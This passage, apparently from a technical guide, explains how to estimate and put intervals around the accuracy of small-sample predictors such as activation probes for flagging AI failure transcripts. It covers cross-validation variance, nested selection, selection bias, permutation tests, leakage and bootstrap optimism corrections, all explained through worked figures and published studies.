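Cross-validation depends only on the second part. If the same linear function of the features, such as twice the first feature, is added to every outcome, the fitted line and the held-out outcomes shift by the same amount in every fold, so the held-out errors do not change. Noise that tilts the whole line therefore does not affect the cross-validation score, yet this is exactly the noise that makes this model better or worse than average. Bates and colleagues note that a cross-validation score from a second dataset with the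 same features and freshly drawn outcomes would be just as good a guide to this model's error.

The proof covers only linear regression without a penalty, and most detectors are penalized classifiers. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the fitted model's own error, and the estimate was slightly closer to the average error. With a penalty, the correlation with the model's own error was also weak. The distinction between the two errors stops mattering when there are far more records than features, because predictors trained on different datasets are then almost the same.

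The team has more features than records, so it should treat its 75% as the average accuracy of its training method across datasets of about this size. To find out whether the predictor it will deploy is more or less accurate than that average, it needs to test that predictor on independent records.

### How large the errors are

Varoquaux measured how far off cross-validation can be by running it on simulated data. He drew records from two overlapping groups, set the overlap so that a linear classifier would reach 75% accuracy, and used cross-validation to estimate the classifier's accuracy. He then tested the classifier on 10,000 new records and compared the two results, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. He reports that the middle 90% of the errors fell within about 15 percentage points either way with 30 records, 10 with 100, 6 with 300 and 3 with 1,000.

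Real brain-imaging data gave similar results. Varoquaux and his colleagues split each of several datasets in two, ran cross-validation on one part and compared the score with accuracy on the other. The errors extended at least 10 points in both directions. The agreement with the artificial data matters because those records were independent draws from a simple distribution, which real records are not.

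Much of this error would remain even if training were perfectly stable. A fixed predictor with a true accuracy of 75% is like a biased coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and a test on n records is like n tosses. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy. With 96 records, this is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 96), or 4.4 percentage points. The fifth and 95th percentiles of the number of correct answers are 65 and 79, so the measured accuracy would usually fall between 67.7% and 82.3%. Varoquaux gives almost the same figure for 100 records, about 7 points either way, and calls it a best case. It leaves out the variation from training, and it assumes that the records are independent, whereas transcripts from the same source often resemble each other.

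The margin is wider for the true-positive rate because only failures count towards it. With 48 failures and a true rate of 75%, the same calculation gives a margin of about 10 points either way, and adding thousands of ordinary records would not narrow it. Beleites and colleagues, who worked with samples of 5 to 25 independent cases per class, conclude that a good but imperfect classifier usually needs 75 to 100 test cases.

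Even with these margins, cross-validation can show that a predictor has learned something. Random guessing would get at least 72 of 96 balanced records right less than once in 100,000 attempts. To account for the training as well, the team can repeatedly shuffle the labels and rerun the entire cross-validation, then count how often the shuffled data score as high as the real data. Varoquaux recommends this kind of permutation test for deciding whether a score is better than chance. The team cannot use it to determine whether the true accuracy is 68% or 82%.

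Varoquaux calls cross-validation "the best tool available" despite its errors. The alternatives he considers, such as Bayesian model selection, depend on assumptions about how the data arose and can fail badly if those assumptions are wrong. They also do not measure how well a model predicts new data. His remedy is larger datasets and analyses fixed in advance, because a team that tries dozens of pipelines on a small dataset can get a high score by chance. He showed this with almost 50 pipelines.

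### Why the usual interval is too narrow

A team would normally report its estimate with a confidence interval. A 90% interval should contain the true value in 90% of the datasets the team might collect. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the 96 individual errors by √96 and multiplies by 1.645 to get the margin on each side of the estimate. For an estimated error of 25%, this gives 25% ± 7.3 points.

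The calculation treats the 96 errors as independent, but they are not. In eight-fold cross-validation, any two of the eight predictors share 72 of their 84 training records, so if the collection contains a few misleading transcripts, most of the predictors will learn from them and make related mistakes. Errors within a fold are also related, because the same predictor made them.

Let a₁ be the variance of a single error, a₂ the covariance between two errors in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between two errors in different folds. For the team's data, the variance of the average error is

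variance = (1/96) a₁ + (11/96) a₂ + (84/96) a₃

The usual interval includes only the first term. Each record's error has a covariance with those of the 95 other records, so even weak correlations matter. With an error rate of 25%, a₁ is 0.1875 and the first term is about 0.002. If the correlation between errors were 0.01, a₂ and a₃ would each be about 0.0019. Their terms would almost double the variance, and the interval would need to be about 40% wider.

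Bates and colleagues found a larger effect in their simulation with 90 records and 1,000 features. They trained a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and computed nominal 90% intervals from cross-validation. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the expected 10%. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

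A better formula applied to the same 96 errors cannot fully solve this. Bates and colleagues report that Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimate of cross-validation's variance computed from a single run is unbiased in general. The spread of the errors within a run shows how much the records differ from one another, so a misleading transcript that raises all the errors together leaves that spread almost unchanged.

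Repeating the procedure makes the usual interval worse if the team treats each repetition as new evidence. Varoquaux compared the usual margin with the actual one for an average over 50 random splits, each with 20% of the records held out. A simple correction, proposed by Nadeau and Bengio in 2003, allows for the overlap. If s² is the variance of the scores across splits, S the number of splits, q the share of records held out and p the share used for training, the corrected variance is

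s² × (1/S + q/p)

With 50 splits and 20% held out, the bracket equals 0.27, whereas the usual formula has only 1/50, or 0.02. The corrected interval is therefore about 3.7 times as wide. Multiplying Varoquaux's usual margins by that factor gives the third column below:

| Records | Usual margin (points) | With the correction (points) | Actual margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±3.4 | ±12.5 | ±15.3 |
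| 100 | ±2.0 | ±7.3 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±1.1 | ±4.0 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±0.6 | ±2.2 | ±2.1 |

The correction removes most of the problem in these simulations, but not enough of it with 30 or 100 records. O'Connell and Speiser show that the correction is exact in large samples only under a particular condition on how training records influence the result, and that otherwise it can be too large or too small.

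DeLong's test, a standard method for comparing AUCs, has a related problem when applied to cross-validated scores. O'Connell and Speiser point out that its variance formula treats the model as fixed, so it leaves out the variation that retraining adds. The *Reference Manual of MEDiml* applies the test this way to check whether its models differ.

### An interval from nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues propose measuring the error of cross-validation directly. Their method hides some records, runs cross-validation on the rest, and checks how far the resulting estimate is from performance on the hidden records. With the team's 96 records and eight folds, it works like this:

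1. Set one fold of 12 records aside.
2. Run ordinary seven-fold cross-validation on the other 84 records, and call the estimated error E_in.
3. Train one predictor on all 84 records, test it on the 12 hidden ones, and call its average error E_out.
4. Record a = (E_in − E_out)², the squared gap between the two.
5. Record b, the variance of the 12 individual errors divided by 12. This estimates how much E_out varies just because it rests on 12 records.
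6. Repeat for the other seven folds, then shuffle the records and start again. Bates and colleagues used 200 shuffles.
7. Average all the values of a, average all the values of b, and subtract: MSE = mean(a) − mean(b).

Mean squared error (MSE) here is the average squared distance between the cross-validation estimate and the predictor's true error. The gap in step 4 comes partly from cross-validation error and partly from noise in the 12-record test, so subtracting b leaves the part due to cross-validation. The usual formula for b is valid because the 12 hidden records were not used to train the predictor tested on them.

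Suppose a averages 0.0200 and b averages 0.0156, a difference of 0.0044. Bates and colleagues multiply this difference by 84/96, or 7/8, because the method ran cross-validation on 84 records and the team has 96. The result is about 0.0039, and its square root is 0.062. A 90% interval therefore extends 1.645 × 0.062, or about 10 points, on either side of its centre, compared with 7.3 points under the usual formula. The centre is the average of all the E_in values, corrected for the smaller training sets.

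In another simulation, with 90 records and 1,000 features, the usual 90% intervals missed the true error 28% of the time and the nested ones 13%. The nested intervals were about 1.5 times as wide. Splitting the data once, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, gave intervals more than twice as wide as the usual ones, and they still missed 16% of the time. The nested method also lowered the miss rate on real data, but not always to its target. With 50 records on crime rates in American communities, the nested intervals missed 14% of the time, compared with 24% for the usual ones, and were nearly three times as wide.

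The method needs far more computing than ordinary cross-validation, which takes eight training runs. Each shuffle of the team's records requires 64 runs, so 200 shuffles require 12,800. These took about ten seconds on a personal computer for the simulated logistic regression, but they would take almost a year and a half on one machine if each run fine-tuned a language model for an hour. The method also assumes that the records are independent draws from one population, so it does not account for transcripts that cluster by source. Bates and colleagues leave its extension to dependent data for future work.

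It also needs adjusting for the AUC, because step 5 requires a separate error for each record, which the AUC doesn't provide. Sun and Tibshirani (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation*, solved a similar problem for the concordance index, which measures how often a model ranks pairs of patients by survival in the right order. They replaced the variance in step 5 with an estimate from the infinitesimal jackknife, which estimates how much each record influences the index. Their intervals reached the intended coverage in simulations, including some with more features than records. For the team's AUC, each hidden fold would contain only six failures, so fewer, larger folds would probably be safer.

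Bates and colleagues call their method nested cross-validation, but many researchers use that name for a different procedure, in which the inner rounds choose features or settings and the outer folds test the result. In the Bates method, the inner rounds serve only to estimate how unreliable cross-validation is. A paper that reports "nested cross-validation" may therefore have kept tuning from inflating its score without providing a trustworthy interval, or the reverse.

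### Small-sample intervals for language-model evaluations

A simpler version of the problem arises in language model evaluation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines benchmarks with at most a few hundred questions. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual interval of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors when samples are large. The paper tests such intervals on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Simple bootstrap intervals also contained it less often than their nominal rate.

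The usual interval fails when every result is correct. If a predictor flagged all 48 failures in a test, the formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. The 95% Wilson interval for 48 out of 48 runs from 92.6% to 100%. In the simulations, both methods came close to their nominal coverage even with few questions, and both take only a line or two of code.

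These intervals suit a fixed system answering independent questions, so a team can use them when it tests a finished predictor on new records. They do not account for retraining, and a Wilson interval around a cross-validation score will usually be too narrow for the same reason as the ordinary interval. For 72 correct answers out of 96, the Wilson interval runs from 65.5% to 82.6%, and the team should treat that range as the minimum uncertainty.

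Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage. The usual intervals failed again in small samples, even with a standard adjustment for clustering. The same problem would affect a test on failure records that cluster by repository or incident.

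## Choosing features and settings without using the test records

All the margins so far apply only if the team fixed its features and settings before it ran cross-validation. But a team with 1,000 activations and 96 transcripts will probably want to keep only the activations that differ most between failures and ordinary transcripts. If it selects them using all 96 transcripts and then cross-validates, it has already used the held-out transcripts to choose the features. This causes selection bias, which can make a worthless predictor look excellent.

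### High scores from random labels

In a version of the earlier coin-toss experiment, exactly 48 transcripts are labelled "failure" at random, and the 1,000 features are assumed to be independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. For each feature, the team subtracts the average among "ordinary" transcripts from the average among "failures". The true difference is zero, but in a sample of this size the measured difference has a standard deviation of √(1/48 + 1/48), or 0.204. The team keeps the 20 features (the top 2%) with the largest differences in either direction. The absolute differences for these features average about 2.67 standard deviations, or 0.54.

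The held-out records show the same differences, because they contributed to the averages that the team used to pick the features. Suppose the predictor adds up the 20 features, after reversing the sign of those that are lower among "failures". Held-out "failures" score about 10.9 higher on average than held-out "ordinary" transcripts (20 features × about 0.54 each), while scores within each group have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. With a threshold halfway between the two groups' averages, the predictor gets about 89% of the held-out records right, and its AUC is about 0.96. On new transcripts it would get 50% right, with an AUC of 0.5.

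The bias grows with the number of candidate features. A standard textbook version of this demonstration uses 50 records and 5,000 random features, and keeps the 100 features that correlate best with the labels. The classifier gives each record the label of its nearest neighbour. Cross-validation estimates its error at 3% on average, but the true error is 50%.

The remedy is to choose the features again in every round, using only that round's training records. The chosen features then have no average difference in the held-out fold, and the estimated accuracy returns to about 50%.

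Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, demonstrated both versions on measurements of 2,000 genes in 62 tissue samples, 40 from colon tumours and 22 from normal tissue. They shuffled the labels 20 times and each time trained a linear classifier on a subset of genes. When they selected the genes using all the samples, the leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. When they repeated the selection in every round, the error was between 40% and 45%, close to the 46% expected from guessing "tumour" at random for 40 of the 62 samples.

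The bias also affects data with a real signal. With the true labels and a different classifier, the uncorrected error on the colon samples was as low as 6.5%, using three genes. The corrected error was about 15% once the classifier used more than seven genes. Several published papers had reported uncorrected figures.

### Tuning settings has a similar effect

A team can also bias its score by trying several settings and reporting the best result. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this on simulated datasets of 40 samples and 6,000 features, with no difference between the two classes. They tuned two kinds of classifier to minimise the cross-validated error, then tested each on 20,000 new samples. The true error was 50%, but the cross-validated error of the best setting averaged 37.8% for the first classifier, which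 had one setting to tune, and 41.7% for the second, which had two. On more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

Varma and Simon explain the bias with a simple argument. Suppose K settings are all equally good, and each estimated error is as likely to fall below the true error as above it. If the estimates are independent, the chance that the lowest one is below the true error is

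1 − (1/2)^K

With ten settings, this is 99.9%. The size of the bias depends on how noisy the estimates are. For a predictor at chance on 96 records, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 5.1 points, even without any variation from training. The best of several independent scores would then average:

| Settings tried | Average best accuracy when none works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
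| 10 | 58% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 67% |

Real settings produce correlated scores, since a slightly stronger penalty changes few predictions, so the inflation is usually smaller than the table suggests.

Too much tuning can also make the predictor itself worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 datasets of 64 samples and used an optimiser to adjust a classifier's three settings to minimise a four-fold cross-validation error. That error kept falling for as long as the optimiser ran, but the true error began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps because the settings were being fitted to noise in the sample. They report that such effects are often as large as the differences between learning algorithms, so if a paper tunes its own method more thoroughly than its rivals, the method's apparent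 advantage may come from the tuning.

### Nested selection

Nested selection allows a team to search for good features and settings without letting the test records influence the search. It has an outer loop that measures performance and an inner loop that makes the choices. With the team's 96 records, it works like this:

1. Write down every candidate combination of features and settings, including the rule for selecting features.
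2. Set aside one outer fold of 12 records.
3. Run seven-fold cross-validation on the other 84 records for every candidate. In each inner round, select the features and train on 72 records, then test on 12.
4. Take the candidate with the best inner score, select its features again on all 84 records and retrain it.
5. Apply this predictor once to the 12 records in the outer fold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other seven outer folds and average the results.

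If the team needs a threshold, it should choose one from the inner held-out scores, because scores on training records separate failures from non-failures better than scores on new records would. It then applies that threshold unchanged to the outer fold.

To build the predictor it will deploy, the team repeats the inner search on all 96 records, then trains a predictor on all of them using the features and settings the search selects. As in ordinary cross-validation, the team deploys none of the eight outer predictors. The outer score estimates how well the whole procedure performs, including the search.

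The outer rounds may pick different features and settings. With thousands of genes to choose from, Ambroise and McLachlan expect the subsets from different rounds to share at most a few genes with the original subset. These differences don't invalidate the score, but they mean the team should not read much into its final probe using layer 17. The team also should not deploy the outer predictor with the highest score, because that would again use test records to make a selection.

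According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Mervyn Stone described this procedure before it had its current name, calling it the "cross-validatory assessment" of a "cross-validatory choice".

Nested selection removed the optimism in Varma and Simon's simulations. It estimated the first classifier's error at 54.2% on the data without a signal, where the true error was 50%. It estimated the second classifier's error at 35.3% in another simulation, where ten of the 6,000 features carried a signal and the true error was 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute both gaps to training on 39 samples instead of 40. This cannot explain the first gap, because a classifier does no worse with fewer samples when there is no signal. The first gap is more likely due to the leave-one-out bias described earlier, since their outer loop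 left out one sample at a time.

### When the inner folds become too small

The main objection to nested selection is that it divides a small collection twice. After the team removes an outer fold, 42 of its 48 failures remain, and each inner round trains on 36 and tests on six. With only 12 failures, four outer folds and three inner ones, each inner round would train on six failures and test on three. A single failure would then change the inner true-positive rate, averaged over the three rounds, by 11 percentage points, so the search would choose almost at random. The best settings for a small training set may also differ from those for the full collection, which usually needs a weaker penalty.

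The outer score is still valid, because it reflects any poor choices made in the inner search. But the team ends up with a worse predictor than it could have had, and uses a lot of computing to get it.

The usual response is to fix the layer, the token position and the penalty before looking at any labels. Ordinary cross-validation is then enough, because nothing is left to select. The team can base these choices on published work or on tests with a different kind of misbehaviour, but it has to check how any published choice was made. If an earlier paper picked layer 17 because it scored best on a public dataset, and the team's records include that dataset, the choice already depends on the team's test records.

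A fixed choice may be a poor one. A compromise is to compare a few clearly different candidates, such as three layers with two penalties each. Bates and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that comparing two models by cross-validation is in some sense easier than estimating the error of either. Both models are scored on the same records, so an unusually hard set of transcripts lowers both scores. With 48 failures, the team may be able to tell a good layer from a useless one, but it is unlikely to be able to rank 28 layers.

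### How many choices a probe involves

A search over probes can become very large without anyone intending it to. Suppose the team tries:

- 28 layers of the language model;
- three token positions, namely the last token of the response, the last token of the prompt, and an average over the response;
- seven strengths of regularisation, the penalty on large weights;
- four wordings of the prompt that it adds to each transcript before reading off the activations.

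This gives 28 × 3 × 7 × 4 = 2,352 candidates, or 49 for every failure. If the team reports accuracy, it must also choose a threshold, and 96 distinct scores allow 97 ways to split the records into flagged and unflagged. Neighbouring layers and penalties give similar predictions, so the search is equivalent to far fewer independent attempts. But even with 100 independent attempts, the best accuracy would average 63% if no candidate could predict failures.

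Prompt wording is the choice that teams are most likely to leave out when they count what they tuned. Someone tries a prompt, looks at the score, rewrites the prompt and tries again, often before the evaluation code exists. The final wording then looks like a fixed part of the method. No program can repeat this process inside each fold, because a person revised the prompt by judgment. The team should either write its prompts using transcripts that it will not use for validation, or list every wording it tried and let the inner loop choose among them. A separate test set also loses its independence if the team consults it while making these decisions.

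Varoquaux showed how much ordinary analysis choices can change a score. He took brain scans of one person looking at pictures of faces and places, recorded over 12 sessions, and swapped the two labels in every other session, so a classifier should do no better than 50%. He analysed the scans with almost 50 standard pipelines, which combined two types of linear classifier with different amounts of smoothing and different numbers of selected features.

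With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest score rose to 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. A researcher who had only four sessions and reported the best pipeline would have claimed 71% accuracy on data with no signal. Varoquaux suggests that scans from the same session resemble each other, so there were fewer independent observations than scans. Failure records from the same source can resemble each other in the same way.

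He also found signs of such selection in published work. In several reviews of brain-imaging research, studies with fewer samples tended to report higher accuracy. Selective reporting could explain this, but he acknowledges that larger studies may also have more varied participants, which would make prediction harder.

### Permutation tests

The permutation test mentioned earlier, which compares the real score with scores on shuffled labels, also works for a whole search. If b of m shuffles score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is

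p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The formula adds 1 to both numbers because the real labelling is one of the possible labellings. If four of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, p = (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

The team should shuffle labels only within each source. If most failures come from public incident reports and most ordinary records from a company's logs, a predictor can score well just by recognising the source. Shuffling labels across the whole collection breaks the link between source and label, so the shuffled scores drop to chance and the predictor wrongly appears to predict failures. Shuffling within each source keeps the number of failures per source the same. A predictor that only recognises sources then does as well on the shuffled data as on the real data, and the test correctly gives no evidence that it predicts failures.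 If several failure records come from one incident, the team should also give them the same label in each shuffle, since they aren't separate pieces of evidence.

After each shuffle, the team has to repeat every step that used the labels, including feature selection and tuning. If it selects features only once, using the real labels, they will fit those labels better than the shuffled ones, and even random data will look significant. If it repeats the whole search, the test is valid even if the score has selection bias. Suppose the best of the team's 2,352 candidates scores 70%. Each shuffle also produces a best score from 2,352 candidates, so the real score has to beat a typical shuffled score of perhaps 63%, not 50%. The p-value would be valid, but 70% would still overestimate how well the predictor performs on new records.

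Repeating nested selection for every shuffle can take a lot of computing. With 2,352 candidates, each shuffle requires about 132,000 training runs. At a hundredth of a second per run, 999 shuffles would take about 15 days on one processor. With 20 candidates, they would take about three hours, which is another reason to try fewer.

A small p-value is good evidence that the features carry some information about the labels within these sources. It doesn't show that the predictor is accurate enough to use, because a predictor with a true accuracy of 60% can pass the test if there are enough records. It also doesn't show that the predictor will work on other sources, or that it detects misbehaviour rather than some by-product of how people assigned the labels. A large p-value doesn't rule out a signal, because 48 failures may be too few to reveal a weak one.

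### Other leaks to check

Nested selection prevents only the leaks that the team has thought to put inside the loop. Three others are easy to miss.

Teams often rescale features, or compress them into fewer dimensions, before dividing the records into folds. This can bias the cross-validation result substantially, in either direction, although many researchers consider it safe because these steps don't use the labels (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019, *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*). For example, if a team keeps the features with the highest variance across all records, it favours features that happen to take extreme values in the held-out records. Those records are then no longer typical of new cases. Of 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validated predictions, seven had preprocessed the whole dataset first.

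Moscovich and Rosset do not know how much this matters in practice, and say that more research is needed, particularly on small collections with many features. But the team can easily avoid it by computing the averages, scales or compressed dimensions from only the training records in each round, training on the transformed records, and applying the same transformation to the held-out ones. The pipeline module in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, does this automatically. The team also needs to ask how the data was processed before it arrived, because the supplier may have already rescaled it.

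**Near-duplicates in different folds.** The score can be inflated if near-duplicate records land in different folds, such as two articles about one incident, two sessions in which an agent repeats the same mistake, or two test scenarios that differ only in a character's name. Splitting a matched pair, which consists of a failure and a nearly identical ordinary record, can make the score too low. If the failure is in the training data and the ordinary record is in the test fold, the predictor will tend to flag the ordinary record. To prevent both problems, the team should look for close matches in the text or the activations, group the related records, and keep each group in a single fold.

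**Features that restate the labelling rule.** In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, an episode counted as a failure only if the developer objected or corrected the agent. A predictor given the whole session can use replies such as "no, undo that". It will score very well but be useless for warning the developer, because it detects a complaint that has already been made. One of the signals in a study of failing training runs had a similar problem. Neither nested selection nor a permutation test reveals this kind of leak, because the relationship between feature and label is real and appears in every fold. For each feature, the team has to check whether the labeller used the same information and whether that information will exist when the prediction is due. If the score drops sharply when the team cuts each transcript off at that point, the predictor was relying on information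 that gave away the label.

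## The bootstrap: measuring and subtracting optimism

The bootstrap builds new datasets from the existing one, whereas cross-validation holds out some records when training each predictor. The team draws one of its 96 records at random, notes it, puts it back, and repeats this until it has made 96 draws. Some records appear several times in the resulting resample, and others not at all. Comparing many resamples with the original collection gives an idea of how that collection might differ from the population it came from.

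A single draw misses a given record with probability 95/96, so all 96 draws miss it with probability (95/96)⁹⁶, or 36.6%. For n records the probability is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, as n grows. A resample therefore contains about 63.2% of the distinct records. The team's resample has about 61 distinct records, and the other 35 draws are repeats.

Researchers use resamples both to estimate optimism and to put an interval around a finished predictor's performance, and the two uses are easy to confuse. They estimate optimism by training a new predictor on every resample. For the interval, they resample the records along with the scores the predictor already gave them, without retraining the predictor. This interval does not remove optimism, so if a predictor has an AUC of 0.98 on its own training records, the interval will be around 0.98 however badly the predictor does on new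 cases.

### Harrell's correction

The statistician Bradley Efron proposed several bootstrap estimates of prediction error in 1983. The version that medical researchers use most carries the name of Frank Harrell, and Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, set it out as an algorithm. For the team it works like this:

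1. Train a predictor on all 96 records and compute its apparent AUC.
2. Draw a resample of 96 records.
3. Repeat the whole training procedure on the resample, including any selection of features and settings.
4. Compute the new predictor's AUC on the resample and on the original 96 records.
5. Subtract the second AUC from the first. The difference is the optimism for this resample.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a few hundred times, average the differences, and subtract the average from the apparent AUC.

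Suppose the apparent AUC is 0.98. A new predictor fitted to one resample scores 0.99 on that resample and 0.85 on the original records, a difference of 0.14. Another resample gives 0.97 and 0.88, a difference of 0.09. If the average difference over all resamples is 0.12, the corrected AUC is 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86.

For linear regression, Bates and colleagues show that bootstrap estimates, like cross-validation scores, describe the training method better than the predictor at hand.

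The correction treats the original records as new cases, although each new predictor trained on about 63% of them. This matters little for a predictor with a few features and many records, but a lot for one that can memorise its training data. In the coin-toss experiment, the labels are random and the 1,000 features allow a perfect fit, so every new predictor gets all of its own resample right. On the original 96 records, it gets the 61 it has seen right and about half of the other 35, for an accuracy of about 82%. The estimated optimism is therefore 18 points, which gives a corrected accuracy of 82%, although the true accuracy is 50%.

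### Out-of-bag, .632 and .632+

The obvious remedy is to test each new predictor only on the records that its resample left out, which statisticians call out-of-bag records. Let eᵢᵦ be 1 if the predictor from resample b gets record i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. For each record, the team averages eᵢᵦ over the resamples that do not contain it, then averages the results over all records:

out-of-bag error = (1/n) × Σᵢ (average of eᵢᵦ over the resamples b that omit record i)

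This estimate is too pessimistic, because each predictor learned from only about 61 distinct records. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) note in *Improvements on Cross-Validation* that the estimate closely matches cross-validation that trains the predictor on half the records and tests it on the other half.

The .632 estimate mixes the pessimistic out-of-bag error with the optimistic training error. Efron's rough argument for the weights concerns how far a test case lies from the nearest training record. He measured this distance by the share of the population that lies closer, so with n training records it averages about 1/n. A resample has only 0.632n distinct records, so an out-of-bag record is on average 1/(0.632n) away. A training record is at distance zero from itself. If the error rises in a straight line with distance, at a rate β, then

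true error = training error + β/n

out-of-bag error = training error + β/(0.632n)

The second equation gives β/n = 0.632 × (out-of-bag error − training error). Substituting this into the first gives

.632 estimate = 0.368 × training error + 0.632 × out-of-bag error

With a training error of 0.02 and an out-of-bag error of 0.20, the estimate is 0.00736 + 0.1264, or 0.134.

The straight line is a poor assumption for a classifier that fits its training data perfectly. It makes no errors at distance zero, but its error can jump to nearly its full value a short distance away. Because its training error is zero whether or not it has learned anything, the .632 estimate is always 0.632 times the out-of-bag error. With random, evenly split labels, the out-of-bag error is 0.50, so the estimate is 0.316 and a useless predictor appears to be right 68% of the time.

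Efron and Tibshirani designed the .632+ estimate to correct this. It needs a no-information error, the error the predictor would have if features and labels were unrelated. If a share p of the records are failures and the predictor flags a share q of them all, this is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is 0.50 when half the records are failures. The relative overfitting rate R compares the gap between out-of-bag and training error with the largest gap that overfitting alone would produce:

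R = (out-of-bag error − training error) / (no-information error − training error)

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368R)

.632+ estimate = (1 − w) × training error + w × out-of-bag error

In the same case, R = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375 and w = 0.632 / 0.862 = 0.733. The estimate is 0.267 × 0.02 + 0.733 × 0.20 = 0.152. With random labels and a perfect fit, R and w are both 1, and the estimate is 0.50, which is correct. For the AUC, the team can use the same formulas with 1 − AUC in place of each error and 0.5 as the no-information value.

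### How the corrections compare with few failures

Efron and Tibshirani compared these estimates with cross-validation in 24 experiments, using training sets of 14 to 100 records and classifiers that included linear discriminants, nearest neighbours and trees. They drew 50 resamples each time. In the median experiment, the root mean squared error of .632+ was 22% lower than that of leave-one-out cross-validation. Part of the gain came from a rule that caps the out-of-bag error at the no-information value, which helps most when a predictor has learned nothing, as in seven of the 24 experiments.

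Leave-one-out is also a weak baseline for judging the bootstrap. In an experiment with 20 records and a nearest-neighbour classifier, the typical error was 0.123 for leave-one-out, 0.110 for five-fold cross-validation averaged over ten random divisions, and 0.099 for .632+. Much of the bootstrap's advantage there comes from averaging over many training sets, which repeated cross-validation also does. *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* similarly found that the bootstrap, repeated cross-validation and leave-pair-out all gave unbiased AUCs on its clinical data, with similar absolute errors.

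Iba and colleagues compared the three bootstrap corrections in a larger study. They simulated patients resembling those in a heart-attack trial, in 80 scenarios with 3 to 40 events (here, deaths) per feature, and built models in seven ways. For each scenario, they simulated 2,000 datasets and resampled each one 2,000 times. They measured the true AUC on 500,000 further patients. With ten or more events per feature, all three corrections worked well.

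The scenarios closest to the team's situation had eight features and either 48 records with 24 deaths or 80 records with 40, which is three or five deaths per feature. Harrell's correction and .632 overestimated the AUC by 0.03 to 0.04. The .632+ estimate had almost no bias for models with a penalty on their weights, but it varied more from dataset to dataset. Despite its lower bias, its typical error for those models was larger, at 0.07 to 0.10 compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for the other two methods. The researchers attribute this to ten-fold cross-validation, which chose the penalty and is unstable in small samples.

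Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, prove that when the number of features grows with the number of records, Harrell's correction can keep a bias that neither more records nor more resamples will remove. A resample has fewer distinct records but the same number of features, so predictors fitted to resamples overfit differently from the original. They are also tested partly on records used to fit them. When the features carry no signal and are few relative to the records, the correction leaves about 29% of the optimism in the AUC.

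Their simulations used logistic regression without a penalty on 1,000 records, about half of them events, with a weak signal. The last three columns show the average error in the estimated AUC:

| Features | True AUC | Harrell | .632 | Ten-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.546 | +0.024 | +0.031 | −0.006 |
| 100 | 0.534 | +0.046 | +0.055 | −0.004 |
| 200 | 0.524 | +0.081 | +0.089 | 0.000 |

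The first row has about ten events per feature. Iba and colleagues found that all the corrections worked well at that level, but their models had true AUCs above 0.7. Park and Lee's error at that level also falls, to 0.006, when the signal is stronger. The ten-events rule is therefore least reliable for a predictor that barely works, which is when a team most needs the correction.

A probe usually has more features than there are records. Jiang and Simon, in *A comparison of bootstrap methods and an adjusted bootstrap approach*, found with gene data that the training error is then often close to zero, so .632+ puts too much weight on the out-of-bag error and becomes pessimistic. They instead draw resamples of several sizes. A resample of 2n draws contains about 86% of the distinct records, and one of 3n draws about 95%. Plotting out-of-bag error against the number of distinct records gives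 a learning curve, which they extend to the full collection. They report that the resulting estimate is slightly pessimistic but avoids the large biases of the other bootstrap methods and the high variability of leave-one-out.

On this evidence, a team with 1,000 activations and 48 failures should rely mainly on repeated, stratified cross-validation. Harrell's correction is a reasonable choice for a predictor with few features. If a team computes both and the bootstrap figure is much higher, its predictors probably memorised the records they were tested on.

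### Putting an interval around the score

The simplest bootstrap interval is the percentile interval. To compute it for a finished predictor on a set of new records, the team resamples the records with their scores 2,000 times, computes the AUC each time and sorts the results. The 95% interval runs from about the 50th value to the 1,950th.

It is harder to get an interval when the only records available are the ones that trained the predictor. Some researchers retrain on each resample and take percentiles of the apparent scores, without any correction. *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models* (2020) found that such uncorrected intervals contain the true value far less often than they should. It proposes two replacements:

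- **The location-shifted interval** subtracts the average optimism from both ends. If the apparent AUCs run from 0.95 to 0.99 and the average optimism is 0.12, the interval is 0.83 to 0.87.
- **The two-stage interval** carries out the full optimism correction inside every resample, then takes percentiles of the corrected scores.

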